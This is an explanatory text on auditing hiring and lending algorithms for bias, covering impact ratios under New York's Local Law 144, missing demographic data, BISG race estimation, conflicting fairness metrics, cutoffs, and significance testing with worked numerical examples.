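Gerchick and colleagues also broke the results down by sex, by race and by both combined. Of these breakdowns, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8. None of those was by sex alone, so an auditor who compared only men and women would have missed them all. In 41% of the cases below 0.8, a non-White group had a selection or scoring rate less than four-fifths of the rate for a White group. The other cases showed no clear pattern.

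The choice of comparison group can raise a ratio as well. Under Local Law 144, auditors compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was. In one of these audits, the auditor seems to have used the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2% of the data. Suppose a small group has a selection rate of 60%, and two larger groups have rates of 50% and 42%. The group at 42% has a ratio of 0.70 when compared with the small group, but 0.84 if the auditor ignores the small group. An auditor can reasonably argue for ignoring it, because a handful of people should not set the standard for everyone else, but has to disclose this in the report.

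### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

These ratios cover only people whose race or sex the auditor knew. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and several audits had far more applicants without it than with it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about clients who did not collect data on ethnicity or gender "because it's sensitive" and wrongly concluded that this made bias impossible.

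Another client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is. If an auditor splits both the selected and the rejected applicants evenly, the impact ratio will be 1 no matter whom the tool selected.

A more honest approach is to calculate how far the missing data could move the result. Suppose an auditor knows of 200 applicants from one group, and the tool selected 100 of them. The most selected group has a rate of 55%, so the reported impact ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.55, or 0.91. Another 150 applicants did not state their race. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the bounds by assuming that all the unlabelled applicants belong to the group in question:

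- **Lowest ratio.** The tool rejected all 150. The group's selection rate is then 100 ÷ 350, or 28.6%, and the ratio is 0.52.
- **Highest ratio.** The tool selected all 150. The rate is then 250 ÷ 350, or 71.4%, and the ratio is 1.30.

The true ratio could therefore be far below 0.8 or well above 1. At the upper end, this group would have the highest selection rate, and the group at 55% would have a ratio of only 0.77. The calculation simplifies by keeping the other group's rate fixed, although some of the unlabelled applicants might belong to that group.

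When the researchers applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked demographic data, 70% of the individual impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8, although most of the reported ratios were above 0.8. The 70% figure depends on the unlikely assumption that everyone who left the question blank belongs to the same group.

The researchers therefore tried a milder assumption, that the unlabelled applicants have the same mix of groups as the labelled ones. In the example, if the 200 known members are a fifth of all labelled applicants, the auditor would assign 30 of the 150 unlabelled applicants to the group, and the ratio could range from 0.79 to 1.03. Under this assumption, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 fell to 28%. But based on previous research on demographic data, they thought the two mixes would rarely match. For example, people who expect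 discrimination may be more likely to leave the question blank.

An auditor can narrow the range without guessing anyone's race, because the employer knows how many of the unlabelled applicants the tool selected. Suppose it selected 60 of the 150 and rejected 90. In the worst case for the group, all 90 rejected applicants belong to it and none of the 60 selected do, which gives a selection rate of 100 ÷ 290 and a ratio of 0.63. In the best case, the 60 belong to it and the 90 do not, which gives a rate of 160 ÷ 260 and a ratio of 1.12. This range is still wide, but much narrower than 0.52 to 1.30. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report the number of unlabelled applicants but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require both.

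### Estimating race from names and addresses

Lenders have a bigger problem with missing data, because US law generally bars them from asking about race outside mortgage lending. They usually rely on BISG estimates instead, for which Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give this formula:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race

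Here P(race | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to a racial group, and P(place | race) is the share of that racial group who live in that place. Suppose, for simplicity, that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are White and 40% are Black. Her neighbourhood is home to 1 in 100,000 White Americans and 6 in 100,000 Black Americans. The product is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 2.4 ÷ (0.6 + 2.4), or 80%. If she moved to a neighbourhood with 3 in 100,000 White Americans and 1 in 100,000 Black Americans, the estimate would fall to 18%.

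The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Relatives who share a name and live near each other violate this assumption. The surname data are also incomplete because the Census Bureau publishes racial breakdowns only for surnames that appear at least 100 times. For rarer names, the estimate relies on the address alone (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, *ℓBISG*, 2026). *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the omitted names include many minority surnames.

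BISG became the industry standard largely because of a 2014 CFPB paper, *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, which described the method and made it easy to use. The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applicants who had reported their race and found it more accurate than surnames or addresses alone. One vendor told Black and colleagues that "it's not perfect, but we can all coalesce around" it. The bureau also used BISG estimates in a series of car loan cases, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether the method was reliable enough to support penalties, and Republican congressional staff called it "junk science" in a report.

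#### How errors shrink or enlarge a gap

Suppose a lender approves 60% of 1,000 White applicants and 45% of 1,000 Black applicants, so the true ratio of Black to White approval rates is 0.75. An auditor assigns each person to the group that BISG considers most likely, which mislabels 20% of each group. The people labelled Black are 800 Black applicants, 360 of them approved, and 200 White applicants, 120 of them approved. Their approval rate is 48%, and the rate for those labelled White is 57%. The measured ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, although the true ratio does not.

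The errors shrink the measured gap because each labelled group contains some people from the other. Chasalow and colleagues show that, within one area, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two groups' shares of wrong labels. In the example, this is 15 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2), or 9 percentage points. The result holds if people of the same race in the same area have the same chance of approval whatever their surname.

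Errors in race labels can also enlarge the measured gap when both the labels and the lender's decisions depend on where people live. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in richer areas and 40% in poorer ones, regardless of race. Of 1,000 Black applicants, 700 live in poorer areas, so 46% get loans. Of 1,000 White applicants, only 100 live in poorer areas, so 58% get loans. The true gap is 12 points. If BISG labels everyone in the poorer areas Black and everyone in the richer areas White, it counts the 300 Black applicants in richer areas as White and the 100 White applicants in poorer areas as Black. The measured rates are then 40% and 60%, a gap of 20 points.

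Xin and colleagues found both effects in one dataset. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race and gave each one the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and sex. Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than White voters' when the researchers used reported race, and $3.42 more when they used estimated race. Using estimated race reduced the difference from White voters for Asian voters, from $2.04 to $1.77, and for Hispanic voters, from $3.55 to $3.32. The dataset may exaggerate the effect of location, since the premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and sex.

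In lending, BISG's errors seem to have hidden part of a real racial gap. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors*, found that these errors, which were related to socioeconomic status, reduced the measured disparity in small business loan approvals by 43%. The researchers concluded that if regulators used self-identified race instead, lenders would lend more to Black borrowers but also shift lending towards affluent areas.

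#### How accurate the estimates are

A method for inferring race can have high overall accuracy and still misclassify many people in one group. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a different method, reports that BISG misclassified 15.1% of Florida voters. Xin and colleagues used a version of BISG that adds first names, and by their counts it classified 81% of the North Carolina voters correctly. It was correct for 91% of White voters but only 65% of Black voters, and it labelled 32% of Black voters White. A lender that knows only the 81% figure could badly underestimate the errors among its Black applicants.

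Using BISG's probabilities directly, without assigning each person to one group, reduces some errors. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned every Florida voter their most likely race, they overestimated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities reduced the errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points. Averaging is also closer to BISG's intended use. Auto Finance News cited a report in which the method's creator said it was meant for studying large groups, and that deciding whether a particular person is Black or White is inherently harder.

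However, an auditor can estimate the size of each group well and still misestimate the gap in approval rates between them. Lenders often count an applicant with an 80% probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of an applicant from other groups. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, explain that this works only if race has no further connection with approval after accounting for name and address, which is rarely true in lending.

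For example, a lender might have two equally large sets of applicants. BISG correctly gives everyone in the first set a 90% probability of being Black and everyone in the second a 10% probability. If the true approval rates are the same as before, 45% for Black applicants and 60% for the others, the lender approves 46.5% of the first set and 58.5% of the second. Splitting each applicant between the two groups according to these probabilities gives an approval gap of 9.6 points, while the true gap is 15.

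Fisher and colleagues instead measure how fast approval falls as the probability of being Black rises. Here approval falls by 12 points as the probability rises by 80, which implies a fall of 15 points as it rises from 0 to 100. This correction assumes that names and addresses make no difference to approval among people of the same race. Because addresses often make a difference, the researchers suggest estimating race from surnames alone, which requires more applicants for the same precision. They also adjusted the starting probabilities for income. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, the typical error in the Black-to-White approval ratio fell from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. The improvement may differ in other cities and types of loan. The researchers work for Stratyfy, a vendor.

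A lender that also offers mortgages can check BISG against the race its mortgage applicants report. If the estimated and reported gaps differ by 5 points for those applicants, an estimated gap of 3 points among its credit card applicants is weak evidence for or against a real disparity. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that people still infer race and sex from names in hiring audits, even though New York City bans the practice.

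### Groups that audits seldom test

Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the categories that Local Law 144 requires, which do not include disability, age, pregnancy or religion. Lenders also limit which characteristics they test for. An engineer told Black and colleagues that firms were "not very interested" in working out how to test for other protected characteristics, because they believed regulators were satisfied with what they already did.

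Age should be one of the easier characteristics to add to a lending audit, because the lender usually knows each applicant's date of birth. An auditor would still have to choose the age bands carefully. If a tool favours people aged 30 to 45 over younger and older applicants, comparing applicants under 40 with those over 40 may show little difference.

Disability is harder to audit because disabled people face very different barriers. A timed game may exclude someone with limited hand movement, while a recorded interview may lower the score of someone with a stammer. If a tool treats most disabled applicants well, their average result may look fine even though the tool rejects nearly everyone with a particular condition. Many applicants also prefer not to disclose a disability to an employer. Asking disabled people to try the application process and report the barriers they meet may teach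 an auditor more than calculating a ratio.

The published audits frequently left out small racial groups, such as Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants, because of Local Law 144's 2% exclusion. When an audit does include them, a little missing data can make the result meaningless. If the auditor knows of 4 members of a group, 2 of them selected, and there are another 20 applicants whose race is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 8% to 92%. Pooling data from several years or employers is more defensible for small groups than in other cases, because the alternative may be no result at all.

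Broad categories can also hide differences in treatment within them. BISG usually groups all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders together, so a test could miss a lender treating Chinese and Filipino applicants differently. Chasalow and colleagues developed a method that can estimate membership of narrower groups from lists of typical names, which a language model can generate. They found that it performed well on groups such as Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 US census. The method could let lenders examine groups that the Census Bureau's surname table does not separate, although its performance on the 1900 population is weak evidence of how well it would work with today's names and neighbourhoods.

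Auditors need separate results for combinations of characteristics because checking one characteristic at a time can hide a gap. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 White men, 40 of 100 White women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. Men and women both advance at 50%, and so do Black and White applicants. But White women and Black men advance at two-thirds the rate of White men and Black women. Each extra characteristic multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer people in each one, so an auditor cannot test every combination. It makes sense to start with combinations where there is a specific reason for concern, such as older women in a job that has mostly gone to young men.

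### People who never apply

Selection rates cover only people who applied. Someone who cannot complete an online form with a screen reader may give up before the employer has any record of them. Lending data also don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Advertising can exclude people even earlier. On Meta platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, an employer or lender chooses an eligible audience, and Meta's software then decides which of those people see the advertisement, partly by predicting who is likely to respond. The people who see a vacancy may therefore differ from the audience the employer chose. *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can lead to biased outcomes. In 2022 Real Women in Trucking, an organisation of women truck drivers, filed a complaint with the EEOC that accused Meta of discriminating against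 women and older workers when it delivered job advertisements.

Suppose a haulage company advertises for drivers to an audience that is half women, but the software shows the advertisement to 9,000 men and 1,000 women. If 2% of each group apply, the company receives applications from 180 men and 20 women. Its screening tool advances half of each group, 90 men and 10 women. The impact ratio is 1.0 because the tool advances both groups at the same rate, but women make up half of the intended audience and only a tenth of those who advance. If the software had shown the advertisement to so few women that they made up less than 2% of applicants, an auditor could have left them out of the impact ratio calculation under Local Law 144.

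A bank might advertise a low-interest credit card to all adults in a city, while the advertising software shows the offer mainly to people under 40. The bank could then approve the same share of applicants at every age, even though many older people never learned that the card existed.

To detect whether an advertisement reached some groups less than others, an auditor needs to know how many people in each group were eligible to see it and how many actually did. The platform holds those figures, and an audit of the employer's or lender's own system will not include them unless someone asks. Without them, the auditor can compare the applicants with the local population of qualified workers or potential borrowers. A large difference would be a reason to look at the advertising but would not prove that the advertising caused it, because people may also stay away for other reasons, such as the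 pay, the hours or the company's reputation.

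## Choosing the fairness metric and the pass mark

After deciding whom to count, an auditor still has to choose which metric to calculate and which results amount to a failure. Either choice can change the verdict on the same set of decisions.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 90% of applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 80% would. Suppose also that the auditor knows whether each rejected applicant would have repaid, which real auditors do not.

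| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 8,100 | 7,200 |
| Would repay, rejected | 900 | 800 |
| Would default, approved | 426 | 379 |
| Would default, rejected | 574 | 1,621 |

### What each metric measures

Four common measures come straight from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 85.3% | 75.8% |
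| True positive rate | approved who would repay ÷ all who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | approved who would default ÷ all who would default | 42.6% | 19.0% |
| Predictive value | approved who would repay ÷ all approved | 95% | 95% |

The impact ratio is 75.8 ÷ 85.3, or 0.89. It measures how access to loans differs between the groups, whatever the reason. Equal true positive rates mean that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. In hiring, they mean that applicants who would do the job well have the same chance of being selected. A gap in false positive rates means that the lender approves applicants who would not repay more often in one group than in the other. Equal predictive values mean that approved borrowers are equally likely to repay in both groups.

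Two other metrics use the scores behind the decisions. The standardised mean difference is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. With averages of 700 and 670 and a standard deviation of 100, the result is 0.3. An auditor can use it to compare tools that score on different scales, or to examine a tool before anyone has set a cutoff. Participants told Black and colleagues that lenders use it alongside the adverse impact ratio and "marginal effects", which express a disparity as a difference in the probability of approval.

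A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group:

P(repays | score, group A) = P(repays | score, group B), for every score

If 80% of group A's applicants with a score of 650 repay, but only 70% of group B's do, the same score indicates a different level of risk in each group. A lender then has a reason to treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group.

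Calibration does not guarantee equal predictive values. Suppose people who score "high" repay 90% of the time in both groups, people who score "medium" repay 70% of the time, and the lender approves everyone at either level. If 80% of the approved borrowers in group A scored "high" and 80% of those in group B scored "medium", then 86% of group A's borrowers repay and 74% of group B's do.

### Why the metrics conflict

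The lender in the first example has equal true positive rates and equal predictive values, but it approves 43% of group A's would-be defaulters and only 19% of group B's. Given the repayment rates, no other result was possible:

1. The lender approves 90% of the people who would repay, which is 8,100 in group A and 7,200 in group B.
2. With a predictive value of 0.95, 19 of every 20 approved borrowers repay, so there is one defaulter for every 19 repayers. That makes 8,100 ÷ 19 = 426 approved defaulters in group A, and 7,200 ÷ 19 = 379 in group B.
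3. Group A has only 1,000 would-be defaulters, and group B has 2,000. The false positive rates are therefore 426 ÷ 1,000, or 42.6%, and 379 ÷ 2,000, or 19.0%.

If p is a group's repayment rate, the general formula is:

false positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × p ÷ (1 − p)

The last part, p ÷ (1 − p), is 9 for group A and 4 for group B. If everything before it is the same for both groups, their false positive rates must have a ratio of 9 to 4. The false positive rates can match only if the groups repay at the same rate, the lender approves no defaulters, or it approves nobody who would repay.

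*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool had equal predictive value for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive values could not also have had equal error rates.

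The lender could equalise the error rates instead. If it approved 90% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default in each group, its predictive values would be 96.4% for group A and 92.3% for group B. Group B's borrowers would default about twice as often as group A's.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They start with calibrated scores that state a probability, so that 80% of the people in each group with a score of 0.8 repay. They also require that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who would default do too. Call these averages y and x. Because the scores are calibrated, a group's overall average score must equal its repayment rate:

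p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p ÷ (1 − p)

For group A this gives x = 9 × (1 − y), and for group B it gives x = 4 × (1 − y). Both equations can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the score predicts every applicant perfectly. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if the groups have the same repayment rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the repayment rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human underwriters as well as software.

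*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) covers the cases between these extremes. If a model's scores are calibrated overall, its violations of the three conditions, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total. A developer who reduces one violation without changing that total therefore increases another.

### Which metric should govern

A system can rarely satisfy every fairness metric, so someone has to decide which one matters most. US disparate impact law starts with selection rates, which an auditor can compare without knowing who would have repaid or worked well. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

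Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment. An employer could advance the best 50 of 100 men and a random 50 of 100 women, and the impact ratio would be 1.0. They also object that a perfect predictor can fail a test of equal selection rates. If 90% of group A and 80% of group B would repay, a lender that approved exactly those applicants would approve the two groups at different rates.

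Comparing selection rates among similar applicants is a partial answer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, uses this approach because earlier interviews with job seekers, recruiters and company representatives had supported it. For a driving job, an auditor might compare only men and women who hold the required licence. A poor choice of what counts as "similar" can hide the disadvantage the audit was supposed to find. Comparing only people with the same current salary, for example, may do this if past employers underpaid women.

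Hardt and colleagues propose equal true positive rates across groups, which they call equal opportunity. They argue that this puts the cost of poor predictions on the lender. If a score works badly for a small group, a lender that only maximises profit may reject most of that group. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve more of them, including some who will default, until it finds a better way to identify those who will repay.

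To estimate that cost, they used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and assumed that lending was profitable to people with at least an 82% chance of staying out of default. They then calculated how much of the maximum profit a lender would keep under different rules:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same score cutoff for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equal true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
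| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Among applicants who would not have defaulted, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian applicants when everyone faced the same cutoff. Equalising the true positive rates removed that gap and cost the lender about a quarter as much as equalising selection rates. These results depend on old data and a simplified model of a lender. A US lender would also struggle to adopt the rule because it sets a different cutoff for each race, which could be disparate treatment. Lenders told Black and colleagues that they avoid using demographic data even when building a model. An auditor can still measure true positive rates without recommending separate cutoffs.

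*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that a lender should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cutoff to everyone. On this view, a gap in error rates is poor evidence of discrimination, because error rates normally differ when groups have different distributions of risk. Forcing the rates to match may require the lender to reject some safe applicants from one group and approve riskier ones from another.

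They also warn that calibration is a weak safeguard. Suppose half the people in a neighbourhood have a 5% risk of default and the other half have a 25% risk. A bank that looks only at addresses estimates everyone's risk there at 15% and rejects them all if its limit is 10%. If Black and White residents default at the same rate, the score is calibrated by race. But if most of the bank's Black applicants live in that neighbourhood, it has rejected many creditworthy Black people it could have identified from their income and credit history.

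Some lenders may rely on a similarly weak check. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that the lawyer's institution compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rate, and considers the model low risk if it does not make the disparity worse. The bank in the example would pass this check because its average prediction for each group is correct.

Equal predictive value can also mislead. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. Half of group A's borrowers have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, so 5% default. All of group B's borrowers have an 8% risk. The lender used the same cutoff for both groups, but group B's higher default rate might suggest that it held group B to a lower standard. The relevant comparison is between people close to the cutoff. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel,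 2016) presents a statistical test that estimates each group's cutoff and distribution of risk together. The test reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the auditor has to infer both the cutoffs and the distributions from limited data.

None of these metrics can identify the cause of a disparity, as Hardt and colleagues showed with two constructed cases. In one, the score draws on a stand-in for race, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups. The scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same statistical pattern in both cases, so any metric calculated from them has the same value. An auditor has to examine what the inputs mean to tell the cases apart.

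The right metric also depends on how people use the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that when a screening test leads to further review, the priority may be to miss an equally small share of the people it should identify in each group, while a professional who interprets scores with a single cutoff needs them to be calibrated. By that reasoning, true positive rates matter most for a résumé screen that leads to an interview, and calibration for a score that sets interest rates.

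For most lending and hiring audits, it makes sense to report the impact ratio first, because it is closest to the legal test and needs no outcome data. If reliable outcome data exist, the auditor can add true positive rates and calibration. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that when an employer uses tools from several vendors and each vendor optimises a different metric, the combined system may not satisfy any of them.

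### How the cutoff changes the verdict

Even after the auditor has chosen the impact ratio, the result depends on the cutoff. Suppose scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations below group A's.

| Cutoff | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below A's average | 84.1% | 75.8% | 0.90 |
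| At A's average | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| One standard deviation above A's average | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.61 |

The standardised mean difference is 0.3 in every row, but the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule only at the lowest cutoff. A small difference in averages produces a larger proportional difference in pass rates as the cutoff rises.

Counting rejections instead of approvals reverses the pattern. At the lowest cutoff, the lender rejects 24.2% of group B and 15.9% of group A, so group B applicants are 1.5 times as likely to be rejected. At the highest cutoff, they are 1.07 times as likely. A lender that approves most applicants can therefore report a reassuring impact ratio while rejecting one group far more often than another.

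New York City's rules for scoring tools fix the cutoff at the median. The first draft compared groups' average scores, but after public comments the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) replaced this with the scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median (*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, 2023). If the two groups in the example are the same size, 56% of group A and 44% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.79. An employer that rejects only the bottom fifth of applicants has an actual ratio of 0.90, and one that interviews only the top 13% has a ratio of 0.61, but both would publish 0.79.

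A pass mark set at the median can also miss a disparity entirely. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two groups that both average 50 but have different spreads. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio of pass rates at the median is 1.0. At a cutoff of 60, only 5% of the first group passes, compared with 24% of the second, a ratio of 0.20. At a cutoff of 40, the first group has the advantage.

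Filippi and colleagues found the same problem in real data. A recruitment company had used ten models to score 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100, with a cutoff of 50. The researchers tested each model for disparities by sex and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four of them, the result under the four-fifths rule depended on whether the pass mark was the median score or the company's cutoff. In three of those four, the ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cutoff but not at the median. The researchers had expected little difference, because 50 is in the middle of the scale. The results might differ more often for a company with a much higher cutoff.

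Filippi and colleagues, who work for the auditing company Holistic AI, suggest two alternatives: the average impact ratio over all possible cutoffs, and the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both can detect disparities that the median misses, but may count cutoffs that no employer would use. A graph of the ratio at every cutoff, with the employer's own cutoff marked, would be more informative. Gerchick and colleagues found that some published audits already report results for the same tool at several cutoffs.

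### Practical and statistical significance

A pass mark has to account for both the size of a gap and the likelihood that chance produced it. Suppose a tool advances 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.6, well below 0.8, but advancing just two more women would have made the rates equal. Another tool advances 50% of 100,000 men and 48% of 100,000 women. The ratio is 0.96, but with so many people, chance is very unlikely to explain even this small gap.

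Auditors often test for chance with a z-score, which divides the gap by the typical size of a chance gap:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and s is their combined selection rate. If the groups had the same chance of selection, z would fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. By convention, a result outside that range is called statistically significant.

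| | Impact ratio | z | Below 0.8? | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 against 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 50% against 48% of 100,000 each | 0.96 | 8.9 | No | Yes |

Some auditors report adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and the z-score is significant. They would report neither tool in the table. The first has too few applicants to support a conclusion, so calling it fair would be a mistake. Even a tool that advanced 5 of 10 men and only 1 of 10 women would narrowly miss the 1.96 mark, so a small employer can pass almost regardless of how its tool works. The second tool almost certainly selects women at a lower rate, but the difference is too small to bring the ratio below 0.8. That difference still amounts to 2,000 women and may be worth correcting if the fix is cheap.

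A range is more informative than a yes-or-no result. For the tool with 20 applicants, the usual 95% range for the ratio is about 0.19 to 1.86, so the data fit almost any conclusion. For the tool with 200,000 applicants, the range is 0.95 to 0.97.

An auditor can build a pass mark from this range. The system passes if the whole range is above 0.8, fails if the whole range is below it, and is otherwise "inconclusive". Suppose the selection rates are 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.9. With 200 applicants in each group, the range is 0.73 to 1.11, which is inconclusive. With 2,000 in each group, it is 0.84 to 0.96, which is a pass. Employers therefore benefit from supplying more data, whereas they would benefit from supplying less if a system passed whenever the gap was not statistically significant.

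### Testing many jobs and groups

The more comparisons an auditor makes, the more gaps will appear by chance. If 20 jobs have no real disparity and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

DCWP's worked example shows how this can happen in a small audit. An invented tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of 12 Asian women, 3 score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's ratio is 0.33. The z-score is about 2.6, which would be significant at the 5% level in a single test. But the audit compares 13 groups with the highest-scoring one. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 13 tests, z would have to reach about 2.9, so the gap would no longer be significant. New York City's rules require the ratio but no significance test, so a reader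 of such an audit would see only the 0.33.

The Bonferroni correction can miss real disparities when there are hundreds of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged jobs on average. The auditor first calculates a p-value for each job, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups had equal chances. The auditor then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% × its rank ÷ the number of tests. For 20 jobs, the limit is 0.0025 for the smallest p-value and rises by 0.0025 with each rank. The auditor finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit and flags that job and every job ranked before it. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03, and none of the others is within its limit, the auditor flags two jobs instead of the four or more with p-values below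 5%.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied this method to 4.2 million applications that Pymetrics had scored for 156 employers. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. These are the shares of positions with adverse impact against each group, before and after the correction:

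| Group | Positions tested | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Most of the positions with apparent adverse impact against Hispanic applicants no longer showed it, while most of those with apparent adverse impact against Black and Asian applicants still did. If Black applicants to the remaining positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended. Counting missed recommendations shows the practical size of a disparity more directly than counting positions.

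The uncorrected results still matter because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, the EEOC may choose to investigate particular employers whose positions show adverse impact. If an applicant complains about one job, an investigator has a reason to test that job and does not need to correct for hundreds of others. An employer can also abuse correction by adding 200 tests of jobs where nobody suspects a problem, which makes it harder for a real disparity in one job to count as significant. The auditor should therefore decide which tests belong together before seeing the results.

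### Selective choice of metrics and data

An auditor who can choose the metric, cutoff, groups and period after seeing the results can often find a combination that looks fair. Gerchick and colleagues call this risk "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. In the example at the start of this section, the lender could publish correct figures showing equal true positive rates and predictive values, and leave out the false positive rates.

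Selective reporting is hard to detect because readers see only what the company publishes. One auditor in New York stated whether each tool had "passed", even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor with a "failed" result. The tools may all have deserved to pass, or clients with bad results may not have published them.

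Developers can also tune a model to a particular test. If they try 150 versions and keep the one with the best impact ratio on the test data, some of its advantage is probably luck and may disappear with new applicants. One institution in Black and colleagues' study limits how often its developers can run an automatic bias check. The limit was meant to stop them from working out applicants' race or ethnicity through repeated tests, but it also gives them fewer chances to tune the model to the check.

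The best protection is a written plan that fixes the data, groups, metrics, cutoffs and pass mark before anyone calculates a result. The auditor can then publish every planned result, label any later analysis as exploratory, and record how many versions of the model the developers tested. If the developers used a dataset to choose the model, the auditor needs a new dataset to test it.

### When only accepted applicants have outcomes

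Error rates have a more basic problem in lending and hiring, where outcomes are observed only for the people who were accepted. The lender in the first example can see that 8,100 of group A's borrowers repaid and 426 defaulted, but not that 900 of the people it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The true positive rate is the lender's approval rate among applicants who would repay, so calculating it requires the number of rejected applicants who would have repaid, which the auditor doesn't have. If the auditor uses only people with known outcomes, the true positive and false positive rates are both 100% for every group, because the lender approved all of those people. Positive predictive value can still be calculated because it covers only approved borrowers, and selection rates need no outcomes.

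The auditor can calculate limits for each group's true positive rate. If none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the rate is 100% in both groups. If all of them would have repaid, it is 85% for group A (8,100 ÷ 9,574) and 75% for group B (7,200 ÷ 9,621). With ranges this wide, the auditor cannot establish whether the two groups' rates are equal.

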